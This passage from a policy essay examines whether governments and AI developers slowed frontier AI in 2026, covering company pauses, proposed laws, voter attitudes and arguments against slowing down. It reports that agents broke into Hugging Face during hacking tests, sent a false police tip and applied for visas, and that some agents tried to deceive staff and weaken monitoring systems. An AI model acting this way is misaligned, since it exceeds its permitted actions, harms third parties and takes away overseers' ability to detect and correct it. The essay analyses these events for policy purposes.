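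*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is understandable, since companies that agree to compete less can also raise prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate about whether existing law can already be used to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. A legal requirement to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

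A company can also pause alone. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress.

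Amodei argues that only a law can make every developer comply. In the two-firm table, a fine of 30 for rushing would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did, while a fine of 15 would do so only if the rival was also careful. As with taxes, a penalty could also reassure a company willing to comply that others will do their share.

On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed instead that developers adopt shared limits on how far an AI system may surpass human intelligence, and prove their safeguards before going further. Nobody knows at what point a system would become uncontrollable, and this sort of uncertainty destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. An agreed limit would at least give developers a known threshold, although it might be in the wrong place, and intelligence is much harder to measure than the poker chips used in those games.

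### The test of 2026

The events of 2026 provide a partial test of whether Martin's strong late reaction extends to AI.

In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Developers disclosed more incidents in the following months. By October, Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and sent a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

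The table lists some of what followed and separates new measures from those that were already under way.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Under way before July? |
|---|---|---|
| August | EU regulators gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, a 2024 law fixed the date |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | No |
| 9 September | California sets up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors | Yes, legislators introduced both bills in 2025 |
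| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | No |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Partly, the two governments had held AI talks in 2024 |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Partly, similar pledges date from 2023 |
| 16 October | American agencies publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing | No |

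OpenAI's pauses are the clearest responses to the incidents. The October practices probably are too. They deal specifically with agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains. The binding rules came mostly from work that began before the incidents. The incidents did not produce California's two bills, though they may have made it easier for the governor to sign them.

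Members of Congress had also started work on AI legislation before July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal by a Republican and a Democrat in early June. Amodei had already complained in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly for AI. After the incidents, senators from both parties pressed for a vote on a safety bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Republican senators then blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly.

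In September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then on 29 September he signed an accord that commits companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The auditing is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which nobody had to check, but a company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose head promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

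Governments elsewhere mostly made declarations. In September, 20 governments and the European Union jointly called for control of the most advanced models, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Rivalry between the United States and China continued. ASPI's *China moves to put AI models under export control* (2026) reports that in October China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted or prohibited exports. In November, American legislators pushed for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Such measures may slow a rival, but they can also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

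By the end of November, more than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the United States had no new federal law on AI safety. By contrast, governments alarmed by COVID-19 had imposed strict rules within weeks. In 2026, on this evidence, governments reacted to AI late but not strongly.

The comparison is a little unfair to Martin, because Italian hospitals were full of dying patients in March 2020. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that, by contrast, no disclosed AI incident had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The autumn of 2026 may therefore be more like February 2020, when people had warnings but few felt in danger. But this defence could excuse any weak reaction, since one can always say that the danger was not yet near enough.

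Some proposed laws would make the government wait until a risk is imminent. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Critics said this was weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would reconsider the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act by emergency order, but also only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Requiring imminence protects companies from speculative orders, but if the last stage of a crisis is short, officials may not be able to prove that a risk is imminent until it is too late to prevent it.

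### What voters want

Americans have supported AI regulation in surveys for some time. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Pew Research Center reported that April that 58% were more worried about the government doing too little to regulate AI, and 21% about it doing too much. Respondents give up nothing by answering such questions, and their answers do not show whether they would change their vote over the issue.

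The November 2026 congressional elections are better evidence of that. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, a "crucial" factor in their choice for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" one. According to Crowell & Moring, the combined 56% covers both AI and data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. The difference matters because someone can oppose a data centre without fearing an AI catastrophe.

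Many voters seem to have had more ordinary worries, such as electricity prices, water, jobs and the influence of technology companies. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters tended to oppose local data centres. General fear of AI may therefore have contributed to the result.

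Voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, and Democrats who had taken a hard line on the centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres, which he had previously welcomed.

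Data centres are visible, and people who stop one protect their own town from its noise and its demand for electricity, so this kind of political pressure has much less of a free-rider problem than pressure to prevent a global catastrophe. But it is a clumsy way to slow AI down, because a company that cannot build in one county can often build in another. Only widespread restrictions would limit total computing power, and companies might then build abroad.

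The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses and that members of both parties have formed a House group on AI safety. But Trump can veto bills, and one of his executive orders ruled out mandatory licences for new models. Some Democrats want to go much further than the FRONTIER Act. A bill introduced in September would pause advanced AI development until a new government department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

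### The case against slowing down

Many people oppose a slowdown because they think a foreign rival would not join it. If American developers paused and Chinese ones did not, China might gain a military and economic advantage, and the world might end up with a system whose makers took fewer precautions. The two countries face the same choice as the firms in the two-firm table. This is a good argument against an unconditional American pause of several years, but a weaker one against a pause of a few weeks by a country that is ahead. It also gives both countries a reason to seek an agreement they can verify.

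David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. He argues that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" but small firms cannot. For example, audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the income of a company earning $20 billion, and all the income of one earning $20 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

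Rules that apply only to large developers would avoid much of this problem. According to Baker Botts, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover a developer only if it built very large models and had either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. But such rules would not cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, some of which may be dangerous, and a law that did cover them could not fully satisfy Sacks.

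Delay can also do harm. If AI helped to produce a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 50,000 deaths. A government might give these patients too little weight because they would be hard to identify, like the children whom school closures harm.

Other critics think the danger itself is exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They thought this would leave time for ordinary safety measures, and favoured making society more resilient over restricting who could build advanced systems. They have also argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

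This last point matters because very large harms can make tiny probabilities seem decisive. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity means about 8 million expected deaths, roughly half the estimated excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. But nobody can measure that probability, and someone who put it at 0.001% would reach a very different conclusion. The record of past technologies cannot settle the dispute because none of them could act independently.

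Companies may also exaggerate the danger, since calling a model too powerful to release advertises its power. In October Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus is poor evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers list remote risks in it to protect the company from lawsuits. Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's decision to give up a release are harder to explain by either motive.

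The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the view that AI agents are ordinary tools that do only what people ask, but they do not show that a catastrophe is likely. A false tip to the police is a nuisance, and even the Hugging Face break-in was the kind of harm that human hackers also cause.

### Prospects for a useful late reaction

AI meets some of the five conditions for a useful late reaction much better than others.

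Ordinary users cannot protect themselves by being careful, but companies and states partly can. A developer that keeps its agents under control avoids lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. A large country would also get much of the benefit of preventing a disaster, as MacAskill argued about extinction risks. But a developer or a country gains far less from its own caution if a reckless rival can cause the same disaster.

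Advanced AI has no equivalent of a pandemic's daily case numbers, and the public learned of most incidents from the companies responsible for them. On 20 October OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to deceive staff and taken steps to weaken its monitoring systems. If more capable agents succeeded in doing this, the warning signs could disappear as the danger grew. Mandatory reporting and outside evaluators would help, provided the evaluators had their own way to detect what the agents were doing.

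A company can stop or postpone training without new technology, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown, but controlling a much more capable system may require methods that nobody has yet developed. A late pause could therefore stop a developer from building a dangerous model, but it might achieve little once such a model was acting by itself outside the company.

Few companies can build the most advanced models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers, so governments could police them far more easily than they could police households. This advantage may not last, because more companies can do what only the leaders could do before as computing gets cheaper, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

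The time available for a late reaction is the most uncertain of the five. If AI improves gradually, governments may have years to respond to larger incidents. They may have much less time if AI systems take over most of the work of designing their successors. Amodei has suggested that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to help build the next one. Such a rule would give evaluators time to find a problem before it carried over to the next model, but only if governments introduced the rule in advance.
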